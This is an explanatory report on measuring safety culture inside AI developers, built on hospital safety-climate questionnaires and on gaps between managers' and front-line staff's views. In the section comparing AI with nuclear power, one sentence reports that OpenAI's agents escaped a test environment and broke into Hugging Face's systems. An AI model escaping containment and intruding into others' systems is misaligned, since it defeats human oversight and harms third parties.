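# Measuring safety culture inside AI developers when leaders and staff see risk differently

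## What is safety culture, and why measure it in an AI company?

Safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation treats safety when safety competes with other aims, such as speed, output or profit. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have assessed their safety culture for decades, mostly by asking their staff about it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have barely begun to do so, although their leaders and some of their staff disagree publicly about how much safety matters.

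Leaders of AI companies say that safety comes first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Anthropic promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that pledge together with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating their rivals. A month later, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired wrote that talk about their case was making colleagues "afraid to speak" up (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI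 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

An outsider cannot tell from such exchanges who is right. Executives have reasons to reassure the public, and they may also believe what they say. People who resign or lose their jobs have seen the company from within, but they are not a sample of those who stay, most of whom say nothing in public. A survey of everyone at the company would at least show how many people hold each view, provided that it kept leaders' answers separate from those of front-line staff, who do the work that could cause harm and do not manage others.

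### Culture and climate

RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, lists several definitions of safety culture in *What is safety culture?*, including the often-repeated "the way we do things around here", and notes that none is universal. For measurement, the important distinction is between safety culture and safety climate, which is what members of an organisation report about safety there at a given time. In *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, the paper behind one of the main hospital surveys, Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006) explain that questionnaires capture perceptions and generally miss the rest of culture, such as behaviour, values and competence. They add that many writers use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, so a "culture survey" is nearly always a climate survey.

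Suppose a developer adopts a rule that anyone may stop the release of a model on safety grounds. An auditor can quickly confirm that the rule exists. Safety climate is what staff believe would happen to a person who used it. Engineers will stop a release when something looks wrong if they expect thanks and a prompt review, but they will probably find a reason to let it go if they expect a poor appraisal or a quiet move to a duller project. Safety culture is the deeper set of priorities that shape how managers respond, such as whether they look first into the concern or the delay when somebody stops a release in the week of a competitor's launch. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised investigators to look for this kind of conflict between stated values and actual practice, and then to find out what drives the practice.

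A survey can record what the engineer expects, but not whether the expectation is correct. If nobody has ever used the rule, staff can base their expectations only on rumour and analogy. Mistaken beliefs still matter, because people act on them. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for its three dismissals, colleagues may have taken them as a warning, and an inquiry into those grounds would not show how many did.

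Part of what staff report concerns psychological safety, the belief that one can raise a concern, admit an error or disagree without being punished or humiliated. The management scholar Amy Edmondson popularised the term. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what earlier disasters can teach AI developers, treat psychological safety as central but insufficient. They argue that permission to raise a concern does not prevent the accident, and that the organisation must also agree beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

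On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued in a teleconference with NASA that the next morning's cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts how pressure to launch had by then reversed the burden of proof, so those who urged caution had to show that the flight was unsafe. The decision-makers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. The engineers had been able to voice their concern, so a questionnaire that covered only that might have found little wrong.

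### From Chernobyl to the hospital ward

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on that year's accident at Chernobyl. Faulty equipment only partly explained the disaster. Kroll and colleagues describe a Soviet industry under constant orders to build faster, and a safety test that staff postponed for many hours, into the night, so that the reactor could keep powering factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognise the hazard that the delay had created.

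The term "safety culture" spread before people agreed on what it meant. IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". It divided safety culture into the framework of policies, resources, rewards and sanctions that management supplies, and the way staff at all levels respond to that framework. On this view, an assessment that consults only management misses how staff respond.

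The group also predicted that everybody in the industry would read its description of a good safety culture and say, "But this is what we do already". Anyone who questions an AI executive will meet the same response. The group therefore added tangible signs that an assessor could look for and questions to explore with staff at various levels, such as whether people follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available. In one example, which resembles the rule about stopping a release, staff worry about safety-related delays in restarting a plant, and the way managers talk to them shows whether safety really comes first.

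The questionnaire used to measure safety culture came from aviation. Researchers had found that most airline accidents involved breakdowns in teamwork, leadership or speaking up among crew members, and they wrote a survey of crew attitudes to these. Others adapted it for intensive care units, and Sexton and colleagues developed that version into a survey for hospitals generally, keeping about a quarter of the airline items. Between 2000 and 2003 they surveyed 10,843 health workers in 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. One respondent in five said it was difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from none in some clinical areas to half in others, a difference that an average would have hidden. If AI developers are like this, a company-wide score could be good even though one team, perhaps the one that tests the most dangerous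 capabilities, has stopped reporting problems.

The study of high-reliability organisations grew alongside this work. These organisations, such as naval aircraft carriers, run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. Their members treat small anomalies and near misses as information about the state of the system, a habit that the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe called "preoccupation with failure". They also share responsibility for noticing trouble widely, while making clear who decides.

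Several proposals would extend this tradition to AI. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers of high-risk AI to give evidence of their safety culture or to score well enough in independent assessments. Their model is the IAEA's visiting expert teams, who watch work on site, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) urges auditors to look beyond whether safety policies exist, and refers to a scale that runs from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial to "generative" ones that search for weaknesses before an incident exposes them.

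A company's documents are weak evidence of its safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the policies in which developers set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. It gave one company 75% for having a strong risk culture because the company's framework mentions embedding "risk-aware practices" in daily work. The company may well do this, but the score rests on its own description, the kind of evidence the nuclear advisers distrusted in 1991.

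### Who can see what inside an AI developer

Leaders and staff can disagree about risk in good faith because they see different things. System safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents as failures of whole systems. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out two conditions that anyone controlling a hazardous process must meet. They must be able to find out what state the process is in, and they must have an accurate model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches the process. At an AI developer, executives decide whether to release a system, but staff several levels below them hold much of the information about its state.

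The division below is an inference from how such companies ordinarily split their work, and the details will vary from one to another.

| Level | Can usually observe | Can rarely observe |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | How models behave in training and testing; which checks people rush or skip | Why leaders chose a deadline; what other teams have found |
| Safety and security teams | Test results, incidents and weak safeguards across several projects | Work that nobody sends them; how much their findings weighed in a decision |
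| Managers | Schedules, staffing and the trade-offs between them | Concerns that staff keep to themselves, above all concerns about the manager |
| Executives | Budgets, competitors, legal exposure and summaries from every division | Raw results, and doubts that dropped out of the summaries on the way up |
| Board | The executives' account, formal audits and major incidents | Daily work, unless staff can reach the board directly |

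Front-line staff come from the first two rows. Senior leaders are the executives and the heads of major divisions. Most managers fall between these two groups, and board members oversee the company without running it.

This arrangement can produce what Barkett and colleagues call "structural secrecy," a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*. Each team works with its own information and incentives, and each report upward is shorter than the one beneath it, so a warning can fade before it reaches someone with the authority to act, even if nobody conceals anything. Barkett and colleagues' evidence that this happens at AI developers is mainly public departures by safety researchers and analogies with past disasters, which makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how common it is. At least one developer appears to accept the premise, since the framework that scored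 75% also states that interviews with engineering teams reveal "early warning signs of risks" that formal evaluations do not supply.

Staff also lack some of the information needed to judge risk. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a test may not know that another team ran it the week before, or that the executives have already postponed the release. Staff know more than leaders about how people do the work, but less about what the company has decided and why.

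### Why hospitals, and where the comparison fails

Hospital work resembles AI development more closely than work in any other industry that measures safety climate. Front-line hospital staff are experts whose judgement a manager cannot easily check. Rank matters a great deal in hospitals, and it appears to affect what people report. *Identifying Organizational Cultures that Promote Patient Safety*, a study of 92 American hospitals, found a weaker safety climate where the general culture was more hierarchical. Hospitals must also keep patients moving, much as developers must keep releasing models. In both places, people can hide harm or fail to notice it. A drug error can be missed because the patient who died was often gravely ill already, and a model's misbehaviour may go unread in a log of millions of lines.

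AI researchers are only partly like nurses in rank. Kroll and colleagues point out that firms compete fiercely for leading AI experts, who can choose among them and do change employers when they think theirs is not serious about safety. Few nurses have that much leverage. This leverage may make researchers bolder than nurses, but it also means that the most worried researchers may leave before the next survey.

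A more serious weakness is that the worst harms people fear from AI are too rare to compare with survey scores. Hospitals record falls, infections and medication errors every day, so researchers can check whether survey scores are related to injuries. But harms such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control are rare or have never occurred. Even if a developer's staff report an excellent safety climate, the fact that it has caused no catastrophe is little evidence that it is safe. Barkett and colleagues call treating such a record as proof of safety false assurance from prior success, and they note that a new technology has no operating experience to correct this mistake.

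Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect. Wasil and colleagues report that American reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, which is too rare to check a survey against. The industry counts lesser events instead. The IAEA's list includes unplanned shutdowns, the number and severity of significant events, and the time that safety systems spend out of service. AI developers have begun to have lesser events too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But nuclear engineers know far more precisely which small failures lead towards a large one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make structured safety arguments as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level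 of capability brings new complexity.

The American study compared 92 hospitals, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, too few for the statistics that hospital research relies on. Also, a nurse often sees the injured patient, while an engineer may never hear that a model harmed someone after release. Even candid answers from a developer's front-line staff will therefore describe how people work there much better than they describe the work's effects outside the company.

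## How do hospitals measure safety climate?

Hospitals usually measure safety climate by giving staff a questionnaire with a few dozen statements about safety and asking how far they agree with each. Interviews, focus groups and ward observation are alternatives, but staff surveys are the most common method, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Patient safety culture*. Much of the evidence on hospitals comes from three American questionnaires. These cover similar topics but differ in who answers them and how they are scored, so comparing results between them is risky.

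### The three questionnaires

Researchers at Stanford University and the Veterans Affairs health system in Palo Alto, California, developed the Patient Safety Climate in Healthcare Organizations survey (PSCHO) because they thought existing surveys had shortcomings. They adapted questions from five earlier surveys, including one from naval aviation and one about anaesthetists' working conditions, according to *Developing Best Practices for Patient Safety*, Baker, Singer and colleagues' report on a project that ran from 2000 to 2004. The first version they sent to hospitals had 94 questions, which they cut to 32 by removing those that overlapped. Later versions have 38, 42 or 45 statements, so two PSCHO studies may have used different questions.

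Medical Data Models, an online collection of medical forms, reproduces the 45-statement version, which has 12 dimensions. Some concern the whole hospital, such as senior managers' engagement and the resources available for safety. Others concern the work unit, including its manager's support and its psychological safety, or the individual's fear of shame and blame. The statements include "Senior management has a clear picture of the risks associated with patient care" and "Asking for help is a sign of incompetence". Respondents choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark a statement as not applicable.

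PSCHO studies survey the whole workforce, from executives to cleaners, and report the percentage of "problematic responses", meaning answers that suggest a weak safety climate. Examples include disagreeing that senior managers have a clear picture of the risks and agreeing that asking for help shows incompetence. Senior managers who respond to the first statement are in effect rating themselves.

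Sexton and colleagues developed the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) from the airline questionnaire. The full version has 60 statements and takes 10 to 15 minutes. Forty of the statements originally formed six dimensions: teamwork climate, safety climate, job satisfaction, perceptions of management, working conditions and stress recognition (how far people accept that stress affects their performance). Sexton and colleagues kept the other 20 because managers who saw the pilot results found them useful. The intensive care version includes the statement "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss mistakes", and the versions for other settings change little more than the name of the place. Another statement is about difficulty speaking up about a problem with patient care. Respondents also rate their communication with each kind of colleague and can write three recommendations for making care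 safer.

Sexton and colleagues opened the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) to anyone who had worked in a clinical area for at least a month and who affected its working environment or was affected by it, including ward clerks and surgeons. Most executives do not work in a clinical area, so the SAQ is better for comparing wards than for comparing leaders with staff. Users report the results either as a mean score from 0 to 100 or as percent positive, the share of answers that suggest a strong safety climate.

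The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, funded the third questionnaire, the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture (HSOPS). AHRQ released it in 2004 with 42 statements in 12 dimensions. A shorter version, SOPS 2.0, followed in 2019. In *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues describe using hospitals' feedback on the first version to simplify the wording, include fewer negative statements and add a "Does not apply or Don't know" answer.

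SOPS 2.0 has 40 questions, of which 32 form ten dimensions. Four dimensions concern errors and what follows from them: reporting of safety events, communication about error, response to error and organisational learning. The others are teamwork, openness of communication, handoffs, staffing and work pace, support from supervisors and support from hospital management. The questions include statements such as "In this unit, we have enough staff to handle the workload" and "In this unit, staff feel like their mistakes are held against them". Respondents also give their unit an overall safety rating, state how many safety events they have reported in the past year, and answer six questions about themselves. All staff, including managers, can take part, and AHRQ reports the results as the percentage of positive answers.

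### From the staff list to the results

*AHRQ Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Version 2.0* (Sorra, Yount and colleagues, 2019), the official guide to the survey, advises hospitals to allow at least ten weeks for the process. The organisers first list the hospital's staff and decide whether to survey all of them or a random sample. They must also choose between a confidential survey and an anonymous one. In a confidential survey, the organisers can link answers to individuals but promise not to reveal them, so they can limit reminders to people who have not replied. Staff may feel more comfortable with an anonymous survey, where answers cannot be linked to individuals, but the organisers then have to send every reminder to everyone.

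The PSCHO researchers avoided this choice by enclosing a separate postcard with the questionnaire. Respondents sent the postcard back to show that they had finished, so the researchers knew who still needed a reminder without knowing what anyone had answered.

They also sampled some groups more heavily than others. In each hospital they invited every attending physician, every senior manager from department head upwards, and a random tenth of all other staff. Baker and colleagues give no reason for this, but their figures suggest that a tenth of the senior managers would have been too few. In 2001 they received 2,643 questionnaires from 12 hospitals, and 14.5% came from senior managers, or about 32 per hospital. If they had invited only a tenth of the senior managers, about three per hospital would have replied, and one person changing their mind could have moved the managers' result by 33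 percentage points. A tenth of the other staff still produced about 111 replies per hospital. Physicians are more numerous than managers but often do not answer. The response rate that year was 47% with physicians and 62% without them, so inviting all of them helped offset their low response rate.

Uneven sampling distorts a hospital's overall result unless researchers correct for it. Baker and colleagues counted each answer from the sampled tenth ten times, then adjusted for each group's response rate. If 66% of managers, 33% of physicians and 50% of other staff reply, a manager's answer counts about 1.5 times, a physician's 3 times and another employee's 20 times (10 for the sampling multiplied by 2 for the response rate). The overall score therefore mainly reflects the views of ordinary staff, as it should, and senior managers' views are visible only when researchers report them separately.

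Reminders can change a survey's results as well as its response rate. Baker and colleagues found that answers to the first two mailings were significantly more problematic than answers to the third, so the hospitals would have looked worse if the survey had stopped after two. Nobody knows how the people who never replied would have answered, so the researchers made one estimate that treated them like early respondents and a more optimistic one that treated them like late respondents.

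The medium can affect both how long a survey takes and how many people respond. *The Culture of Safety in California Hospitals* describes the first PSCHO survey, which ran for six months from April 2001 and took three mailings. Web surveys are quicker, but only 38% of the people invited to the final SOPS 2.0 pilot, which ran entirely online, completed it. *Patient safety in surgical environments* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2010) reports a 62% response rate among operating theatre staff at a Norwegian hospital, where the researchers followed up their emails with a paper version. Some staff had trouble logging in or had no time between other duties, and 41% of respondents answered on paper. The SOPS pilot and the Norwegian survey took place in different countries, so the paper version may not explain the whole difference in response rates.

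Organisers then group the answers by unit and by job. The Clinical Excellence Commission, a state health agency in New South Wales, recommends in *Implementing safety culture surveys* a response rate of at least 30% and at least eight respondents in any group that receives its own result. It advises teams of fewer than eight to hold a facilitated discussion instead, because colleagues could guess who gave which answer. Larger teams also discuss their scores, starting with the question "Does this look like your team?" The 30% minimum is low, because it allows a ward to publish a score when 70% of its staff have not responded.

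Hospitals need to compare their scores with those of other hospitals to interpret them. AHRQ collects survey results in its *SOPS Hospital Database* and sends each participating hospital a private report comparing it with the rest. The 2024 edition covers 445 hospitals and more than 280,000 respondents. The average share of positive answers was 64% for response to error and 55% for staffing, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. A hospital that scored 60% on staffing would therefore be above average, even though 40% of its answers were neutral or negative. AHRQ warns that the database does not represent all American hospitals, since participation is voluntary.

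Such comparisons also depend on every hospital using the same survey wording. While developing SOPS 2.0, Sorra and colleagues randomly assigned staff in 44 hospitals to the old version or a draft of the new one. Scores on the draft averaged 17 percentage points higher, although the two groups worked in the same units at the same time. The developers decided this difference was too large and restored some of the old wording. In a second trial, in 25 hospitals, scores on the new version still averaged seven points higher on most comparable statements and four points lower on a few. A hospital that changed versions could therefore have reported an improvement without becoming any safer.

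### Turning answers into a score

Suppose 200 people respond to the statement "Management acts on safety concerns". Twenty strongly disagree, 30 disagree, 40 are neutral, 70 agree and 40 strongly agree. A PSCHO study would count the 50 who disagree or strongly disagree and report 25% problematic responses. A SOPS study would count the 110 who agree or strongly agree and report 55% positive responses. Neither figure includes the 20% who are neutral.

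To find the mean on the SAQ's scale, a researcher gives each answer a value from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The values here add up to 680, and dividing by 200 gives 3.4. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25 converts this to a scale from 0 to 100:

(3.4 − 1) × 25 = 60

All three figures are correct, but they leave different impressions. A quarter of staff reporting a problem sounds like a warning, while 55% positive sounds like a modest majority in favour. A mean of 60 sounds like a middling exam mark, and readers could easily think it means that 60% of staff are satisfied.

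The choice of score also determines which changes a hospital can notice. The table compares the example with two other sets of 200 answers. In the second row, everyone who was neutral has moved to "disagree". In the third, staff have split into two opposing groups.

| Answers | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Problematic | Positive | Mean (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
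| Original example | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 25% | 55% | 60 |
| Neutral staff now disagree | 20 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 40 | 45% | 55% | 55 |
| Two camps | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 40% | 60% | 60 |

A hospital that tracked only percent positive would miss the change in the second row, where 40 more people reported a problem. A hospital that tracked only the mean would see no difference between the first and third rows. Reporting the full distribution of answers avoids both mistakes and requires only five numbers.

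Neutral answers are hard to interpret because they may come from people who have no view, do not know, or would rather not say. In the California and Nevada hospitals, Baker and colleagues found that 18% of answers were problematic and about as many were neutral. They reported the neutral answers because these might also be a sign of weak safety culture.

SOPS 2.0 deals with part of this difficulty through its "Does not apply or Don't know" option. In the final pilot, 34% of respondents chose that option for a statement about having enough time to exchange information at shift changes. The statement's score of 72% positive excludes them. This seems reasonable, since most of the people who chose it for such statements had no contact with patients, but the same rule would also exclude a nurse who knew the answer and preferred not to give it.

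Researchers must reverse the scoring of negatively worded statements before calculating any results. If the same 200 answers were responses to the statement that asking for help is a sign of incompetence, the results would be 55% problematic, 25% positive and a mean of 40.

Some users of the SAQ add a cut-off. *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture*, a 2026 Norwegian study, treats a score of 75 or more as positive. For a single statement, this is the same as counting everyone who agrees or strongly agrees, because "agree" scores exactly 75. The result can differ when a researcher averages several statements for each person. Someone who agrees with three statements and is neutral on a fourth averages 68.75 and does not count as positive. Someone who strongly agrees with two and is neutral on the other two averages 75 and does count, despite endorsing only half of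 the statements.

### Testing whether a questionnaire works

Researchers group statements into dimensions because a single statement is easy to misread. They then need to show that the statements in a dimension belong together. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and, for statements with similar variances, is approximately

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Three statements with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.75, and six give 0.86, so a longer dimension looks more reliable even if its statements are no more closely related. Researchers generally want at least 0.70. In SOPS 2.0, nine of the ten dimensions passed, with values from 0.72 to 0.89. Staffing and work pace reached only 0.67, but the developers kept it because they thought the subject too important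 to drop.

A dimension can have a low alpha even when its statements are sound. The staffing dimension covers staff numbers, long hours, reliance on temporary staff and the pace of work. A ward might avoid long hours by hiring temporary staff, and its staff would then accurately rate it well on hours and poorly on temporary staff. The average for the dimension would be hard to interpret, and the hospital would learn more from the answers to each statement.

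Factor analysis tests the questionnaire's whole structure by examining which statements people tend to answer alike and whether those groups match the intended dimensions. For the PSCHO, Singer, Meterko and colleagues (2007) sent 38 statements to 42,249 workers in 105 hospitals and received 21,496 replies, a response rate of 51%. They split the respondents at random, used one part to find the dimensions and tested them on the other, which guards against patterns that appear in one set of answers only by chance. They found nine dimensions, with alphas from 0.50 to 0.89, so at least one was well below the usual standard.

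The SAQ's validation study used the answers from Sexton and colleagues' 203 clinical areas, where 67% of recipients returned the questionnaire. Its overall reliability was 0.90 on a measure similar to alpha. But the planned six-dimension structure fitted the answers acceptably only after the researchers dropped ten of the questionnaire's 40 statements. The final version still described differences between individuals better than differences between clinical areas. On one measure of error, which the researchers wanted to be no more than 0.10, it scored 0.04 within clinical areas and 0.17 between them. This is a weakness because the SAQ is mainly used to compare clinical areas, and Sexton and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire needed further refinement.

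Some outside evidence also supports the validity of Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) scores. Intensive care units with poor teamwork scores received more written comments about the need for better communication, and SAQ scores were related to middle managers' ratings of the same institutions on a different checklist.

Later studies have not always reproduced the structure that a questionnaire's developers found. When Haugen and colleagues analysed 358 answers to the Norwegian HSOPS, they found ten dimensions instead of the original 12. Organisational learning and feedback about error worked better as one dimension than as two, and staffing had an alpha of only 0.59. Dutch and British studies had also departed from the original 12 dimensions, and the Dutch alpha for staffing was 0.49. *Hospital Safety Culture in Taiwan* surveyed more than 45,000 health workers with a Chinese version of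 the SAQ and tested five of its dimensions, leaving out stress recognition.

These failures cast doubt on comparisons between countries. Haugen and colleagues compared their results with those from American hospitals, where 72% of answers about management's support for safety were positive. In the Norwegian operating theatres, 22% were positive, and an earlier survey of a whole Norwegian hospital had found 25%. But on whether staff could make errors without punishment, the Norwegian theatres scored 72% and the American hospitals 44%. Norwegian managers may really do less for safety and punish less. It is also possible that people in the two countries understand the statements differently, or that one group praises its managers more readily. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

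Translators sometimes change whom a survey item is about. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* describes a version of the PSCHO in which "I have enough time to complete patient care tasks safely" became a statement about whether "staff" have enough time. Respondents may find the new wording easier to answer frankly, but they are now judging their colleagues' experience as well as reporting their own.

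The last check is whether people in the same group agree. Ten colleagues who are all neutral have a mean score of 50, and so do ten who are split evenly between the two extremes, but only the first group has anything like a shared climate. Sexton and colleagues found more variation between clinical areas than among colleagues within them, and they compare a hospital to a corporation containing several distinct organisations.

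Researchers can also calculate how reliably an average distinguishes one group from another. The usual formula is B / (B + W/n), where B is the variance between groups, W is the variance within them, and n is the number of respondents per group. In the SOPS 2.0 pilot, where hospitals had an average of 174 respondents, nine of the ten dimensions reached 0.70 or more. Reliability can be this high even if hospitals differ very little. If only 2% of the variation in answers lay between hospitals, 174 respondents per hospital would give a reliability of 0.78, but ten would give 0.17. A large hospital's score can therefore be reliable when a small team's is mostly noise, unless teams differ from one another much more than hospitals do.

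None of these tests involves counting injuries, so a questionnaire can pass them all even if staff misjudge how safe their ward is.

### Which versions are in use in 2026

SOPS 2.0 is now the standard American version. AHRQ's *SOPS® Hospital Survey* encourages hospitals to use it, although the 2004 version is still available. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, now has a patient safety measure. To satisfy one part of it, a hospital must survey its staff every year, or every two years with a shorter "pulse" survey of selected units in between. AHRQ lets hospitals build the pulse survey from complete SOPS dimensions so that they can compare the results with earlier ones.

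The comparison database is also still running. AHRQ announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) that it would seek approval to continue the database unchanged. AHRQ's *The SOPS® Databases Submission System* lists 1 to 19 June 2026 as the latest period for hospitals to submit results.

Hospitals now use the SAQ mainly in shorter forms. UTHealth Houston, where part of the team worked, recommends a short form on its page *Safety Attitudes and Safety Climate Questionnaire* and notes that its researchers typically use only the first 13 statements, which cover teamwork and safety climate. Norwegian hospitals use the same two dimensions as national indicators, within a longer staff survey that nobody has validated as a whole. Hospitals in New South Wales still use the short form.

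PSCHO appears to be mainly a research instrument. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care does not list it among the tools used in Australia, and recommends its own adaptation of SOPS 2.0, which it tested in nine hospitals. The adaptation has 26 statements in nine dimensions. It omits the SOPS 2.0 dimension on staffing and work pace, so a hospital that relies on it gets no separate score for whether staff have enough colleagues and time to work safely.

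## How differently do hospital managers and front-line staff see safety?

Senior managers usually describe a safer hospital than front-line staff do, whichever questionnaire they answer. In the most detailed American study, 12.4% of senior managers' answers were problematic, compared with 17.6% of front-line workers' answers. The gap is much wider on some subjects than on others, and in a few comparisons there is no gap or managers describe a less safe hospital than staff do.

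### The American hospital surveys

*The Culture of Safety in California Hospitals* provided early evidence of the gap, using a 2001 survey sent to 6,312 people at 15 hospitals. On average, 18% of answers were problematic. Front-line workers gave more of these answers than senior managers, and clinicians, especially nurses, gave more than non-clinical staff. All 15 hospitals belonged to a patient safety consortium, so they may have been more interested in safety than most.

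Researchers then surveyed staff at a random sample of 92 US hospitals between March 2004 and May 2005. They again sampled senior managers and physicians more heavily than other staff. *Patient Safety Climate in 92 US Hospitals* reports that they received 18,361 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 52%, and that 17% of the answers were problematic. The figures in the table come from AHRQ's *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary of the results by rank.

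| Problematic answers | Senior managers | Front-line staff | Gap (points) | Front-line rate divided by managers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12.4% | 17.6% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Fear of blame or punishment | 18.8% | 33.8% | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Safety norms in the unit | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| All questions, nurses only | 11.5% | 19.1% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| All questions, physicians only | 16.1% | 17.0% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

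The questionnaire had 38 questions, so a typical senior manager gave about 4.7 problematic answers and a typical front-line worker about 6.7, a gap of about two answers per person. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, which compares the ranks, reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.8 percentage points. Its analysis includes models that compare people within the same hospital, so the gap is not merely due to more managers replying in the safer hospitals.

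Supervisors fell between the two groups, with a rate of about 15.5%. That was 3.1 points above the rate for senior managers, or roughly two-thirds of the gap between senior managers and front-line staff, so supervisors were closer to the front line.

The gap between senior managers and front-line staff was three times as wide on fear of blame for mistakes as it was overall. A third of front-line answers on this subject were problematic, compared with fewer than a fifth of senior managers' answers. But about 30% of respondents reported at least one instance of unsafe care, and the share was similar among senior managers, supervisors and front-line staff. This is probably why the ranks differed on only seven of the survey's eight dimensions. If AI developers are similar, a survey that covered only the incidents people had seen would miss most of the disagreement between leaders and staff.

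The gap also depended on profession. It was 7.6 points among nurses, less than one point among physicians, and in between for other professions. Front-line nurses and physicians were only about two points apart, but among senior managers, physicians gave more problematic answers than nurses (16.1% against 11.5%). The researchers suggest that physicians who become managers usually keep treating patients, while nurses who become managers usually stop.

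Emergency department staff also reported the worst safety climate, and people in nonclinical areas reported the best. Nurses were more negative than physicians about how far their unit supported and recognised safety efforts, while physicians were slightly more afraid of shame. On other subjects, the difference between the two professions varied by work area. A hospital that compared only managers with staff would miss these differences.

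According to AHRQ's summary, the hospitals with the widest gaps also tended to have the worst safety climates. Press Ganey, which surveys staff and patients for American health systems, likewise reports a larger gap between nurses and managers at lower-performing organisations. The gap was widest on staffing and on whether senior managers provide a climate that promotes safety.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose 12% of managers' answers are problematic in each of two hospitals, while the front-line rate is 15% in the first and 25% in the second. The gap is 3 points in the first hospital and 13 in the second. The second also has the worse overall climate, because front-line staff make up most of its workforce. The pattern would appear even if managers everywhere gave identical answers, so it does not by itself show that managers in hospitals with poor safety climates are unusually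 unaware of problems.

### Veterans Affairs hospitals and nursing homes

*Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* lists a 2008 overview of hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs among the studies that found more favourable views among managers. In 2007 researchers surveyed 30 of these hospitals and 67 other American hospitals. They received 5,511 replies from Veterans Affairs staff (a 50% response rate) and 13,841 from staff at the other hospitals (41%). The main purpose was to compare hospitals with naval aviation, and the survey found a wider gap between the views of hospital managers and their front-line staff than between those of naval commanders and theirs.

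Quach, Kazis and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Climate in Nursing Homes*, looked for the same gap in 56 of the department's nursing homes. They compared senior managers with three groups of direct-care staff (licensed nurses, nursing assistants, and clinicians or specialists), adjusting for length of service, shift and weekly hours. Managers gave higher ratings than all three groups on two subjects: how colleagues dealt with one another over safety, and the nursing home as a whole. The three groups largely agreed with each other on both.

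The differences were between a third and a half of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average manager was more positive than 63% to 69% of direct-care staff, so roughly a third of staff were still more positive than the average manager. The evidence is weaker than in the hospital studies because only 26% of those invited replied, and the 1,316 responses average about 24 per home, including managers.

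### Surveys published since 2020

AHRQ's *2022 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report Appendixes* (2022) provides the most detailed recent figures, with results from the newer AHRQ questionnaire broken down by job. The table compares 15,322 managers, from ward supervisors to chief executives, with 65,152 nurses and 8,876 physicians. The physician group includes doctors in training and physician assistants.

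| Percent positive | Managers | Nurses | Physicians | Managers minus nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management's support for safety | 78 | 56 | 61 | 22 |
| Response to error | 82 | 62 | 58 | 20 |
| Communication about error | 87 | 68 | 63 | 19 |
| Organisational learning | 85 | 67 | 68 | 18 |
| Staffing and work pace | 62 | 48 | 46 | 14 |
| Supervisor's support for safety | 91 | 78 | 78 | 13 |
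| Openness of communication | 87 | 74 | 74 | 13 |
| Reporting of safety events | 81 | 72 | 65 | 9 |
| Teamwork | 90 | 83 | 85 | 7 |
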